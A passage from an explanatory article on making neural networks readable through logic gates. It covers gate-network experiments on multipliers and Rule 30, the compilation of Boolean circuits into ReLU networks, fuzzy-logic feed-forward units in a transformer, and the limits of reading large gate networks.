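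For 3-bit numbers, a network with three hidden layers of 12 units reached a solution after about 500,000 steps. A network with only two such layers never reached one. Elser and Lal show successful runs but give no success rate for either multiplier, and they don't expect the circuits to extend to larger numbers. They repeated a different task, in which a network had to produce 32 random strings of 32 bits from 5-bit codes. All 20 attempts succeeded with one choice of margin, but none succeeded with a larger or smaller one.

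### One rule, two circuits

Another test used Rule 30, which updates a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next value is x XOR (y OR z), where x is its left neighbour, y is the cell itself and z is its right neighbour. Elser and Lal trained a network on a row of 16 cells, then traced the large weights back from individual outputs.

One output used the expected formula, written with ANDs and ORs. Another used the majority of three intermediate signals:

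| x, y, z | NOT majority(x, y, z) | NOT x AND y | x OR z | Majority of these three | x XOR (y OR z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This is good evidence that a person can read such a network, at least when each output depends on three inputs. It also shows that one network can contain different circuits for the same rule. Someone who read the second circuit without knowing Rule 30 could easily miss that the two outputs follow the same rule.

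The method works best when an exact circuit exists. After training on 256 examples of a random circuit with 32 inputs, it predicted nearly all output bits correctly for new inputs, while ordinary ReLU networks predicted about 74% correctly. But when Elser and Lal trained a network to generate 1,024 images of handwritten fours from 16 codes, no exact solution was possible and the gap stayed above 0.4. Most neural network tasks are more like the handwritten fours than the random circuits.

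### Learning the rule first

Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, learn a Boolean circuit first and then turn it into a ReLU network. Their method builds the circuit in stages, starting from part of a truth table:

1. For each input bit, it looks at pairs of training examples that differ only in that bit and measures how often their answers differ.
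2. It keeps the few bits with the most influence, groups the examples by the values of those bits, and takes the majority answer in each group.
3. Espresso, a standard program for simplifying logic, turns these answers into an OR of ANDs. It can choose either answer for groups that are tied or empty.
4. The remaining mistakes become the target for the next stage, and an XOR combines the new rule with the earlier ones.

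Suppose the true rule is c XOR (a AND b), the method is given the whole truth table, and each stage can use only two bits. Flipping c always changes the answer, while flipping a or b changes it half the time, so the first stage selects c and, say, a. When a is 0, the answer is c. When a is 1, 0 and 1 are equally common answers for either value of c, so the simplest rule is "c". This rule is wrong exactly when a and b are both 1. The second stage finds a AND b, and XORing it with the first rule gives the correct answer for every input.

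The method then replaces each gate with a few ReLU units. The two-input XOR, for example, uses the same h − 2k as the small XOR network from earlier. The network matches the circuit for every binary input, however many gates the circuit has.

The network is guaranteed to match the circuit only when the inputs are bits. If both inputs are 0.5, their sum is 1, so the XOR part outputs 1 and the AND part outputs 0, just as if one input were on and the other off. Further training with gradient descent can also break the match. Since the circuit comes first, turning it into a network only lets people use it as part of a larger network and doesn't make it easier to read.

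Nor does an exact match mean that the circuit has learned the right rule. Ghoukasian and Kratsios tested the method on random truth tables in which only some of the inputs mattered:

| Inputs | Inputs that matter | Training examples | Bits per stage | Compiled network | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 1,000 | 8 | 99.3% | 72.7% |
| 20 | 8 | 1,048,576 (all) | 6 | 91.8% | 100% |
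| 21 | 10 | 2,097,152 (all) | 8 | 90.4% | 100% |

The method did very well when one stage could use all the inputs that mattered. When one stage couldn't, the circuit was still wrong for 8% to 10% of input combinations after 20 stages, even though training had included all of them. With 23 inputs and 4,000 examples, accuracy was only 60.7%. For each input, only about one pair of examples would be expected to differ in that input alone, so the method had little chance of finding the inputs that mattered. Running Espresso on all 23 inputs gave 100% accuracy, but took nearly ten minutes instead of one second.

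These experiments measured accuracy and running time, not readability. Most random truth tables have no short formula, so even a perfect circuit for one would usually be long, and a reader would learn very little from it.

### Fuzzy logic in a language model

A language model has to learn its own features before it can combine them, because text doesn't come as a short list of meaningful bits. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a transformer with 125 million parameters in which some units combine features by fixed rules. These units come in pairs, and each pair uses sigmoids to compute two values, A and B, between 0 and 1. One unit outputs A × B, meaning "A and B", and the other outputs A × (1 − B), meaning "A but not B". Each layer has 384 of these pairs and 2,304 ordinary units.

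The model predicted text almost as well as an ordinary one of the same size. After two passes through the training data, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 18.36, compared with 18.32 for the ordinary model. It scored lower on a grammar test, at 79.0% compared with 82.3%. A version without any ordinary units broke down early in training.

Oskin argues that only the first layer really used two-part logic. In deeper layers, he says, B settled near 0.5, so both outputs were about half of A and the pair acted like a single ordinary unit. He bases this on averages, some of which are shown here with the ratio of two columns added:

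| Layer | Average A | Average B | Average A × B | A × B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.286 | 0.484 | 0.134 | 0.47 |
| Second | 0.032 | 0.504 | 0.017 | 0.53 |
| Fifth | 0.076 | 0.504 | 0.040 | 0.53 |
| Ninth | 0.051 | 0.503 | 0.025 | 0.49 |
| Twelfth | 0.067 | 0.506 | 0.034 | 0.51 |

The averages are weak evidence for this. B would average 0.5 if it were always 0.5, but also if it were 0 half the time and 1 the other half, in which case it would be very informative. A × B is much smaller in the deeper layers mainly because A is smaller there, since A × B is about half of A in every layer, including the first.

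How much B varies is a better guide. Oskin measured this in later versions of the model, averaging over all 12 layers. In 51% to 55% of the pairs, A and B both varied and carried separate information, while in 43% to 49% one of them was nearly constant. These versions also had units that track whether a feature appeared earlier in the text, and he reports that the logic spread to deeper layers when these units were included.

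Some of the tracking units were readable. For example, one kind responds to a comparative such as "larger" and helps predict the word "than". But the readable units made up only a few percent of the network. Oskin also found that A and B usually mix several features, so a reader may know for certain that a unit computes "A but not B" and still be unable to say what A or B means.

### Known gates, unknown signals

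Gates have advantages for a reader. A gate applies the same known rule to every input, so nobody has to infer the rule from examples. Switching a wire from 0 to 1 has an exact meaning, and a program can prove that two circuits are equivalent. Software can also remove redundant gates. For instance, it can simplify (a AND b) OR (a AND NOT b) to a. Many gates in the CIFAR-10 network only copied or inverted a signal, and software could remove most of these without changing the network's answers.

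These advantages matter most when the circuit is small and the inputs have names. The multiplier and Rule 30 meet both conditions, as do the formulas of about ten symbols each that Li and colleagues obtained.

A large gate network is much harder to read. Knowing that gate 31,407 is the XNOR of gates 20,118 and 22,965 is little more informative than knowing a weight. The smaller MNIST network has 48,000 gates, which is fewer than the 118,282 parameters in the ordinary network with similar accuracy, but still far too many to understand one at a time.

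People usually understand large circuits by finding repeated parts, such as the adders in the multiplier chip c6288. Random wiring makes such parts unlikely. The usual full adder needs an XOR and an AND that take the same two inputs. In a layer of 12,000 gates, suppose each gate takes a random pair of the 12,000 signals from the layer before. There are about 72 million possible pairs of signals and about as many pairs of gates, so on average only one pair of gates per layer would share both inputs. The network could still add by copying signals and combining them later, but someone looking for ordinary adders would probably find none.

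Simplifying the circuit doesn't solve this problem. Software that looks for the fewest gates may merge parts that a person would rather keep separate, as in the eight-gate multiplier, and it can't name the signals. Researchers would still have to find out when each important wire is on and test their interpretation with interventions, much as they do in ordinary networks. Researchers could explain some subnetworks of weight-sparse transformers, which have no gates, because the subnetworks had few parts and several of the parts had recognisable meanings.

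No one seems to have measured whether people understand gate networks better than ordinary ones. The closest evidence comes from language research, cited by Ghoukasian and Kratsios, in which people judged sentences with "more than half" more slowly and less accurately than sentences with "all" or "some". Ghoukasian and Kratsios leave out majority gates partly for this reason, while Elser and Lal build their networks from majority gates and defend them as simple. Sentences are very different from circuits, so the research can't settle which choice is easier to read. Researchers could compare gate networks with ordinary ones directly by giving people one of each, trained on the same task, and asking them to predict what each would do after a change to one of its units.
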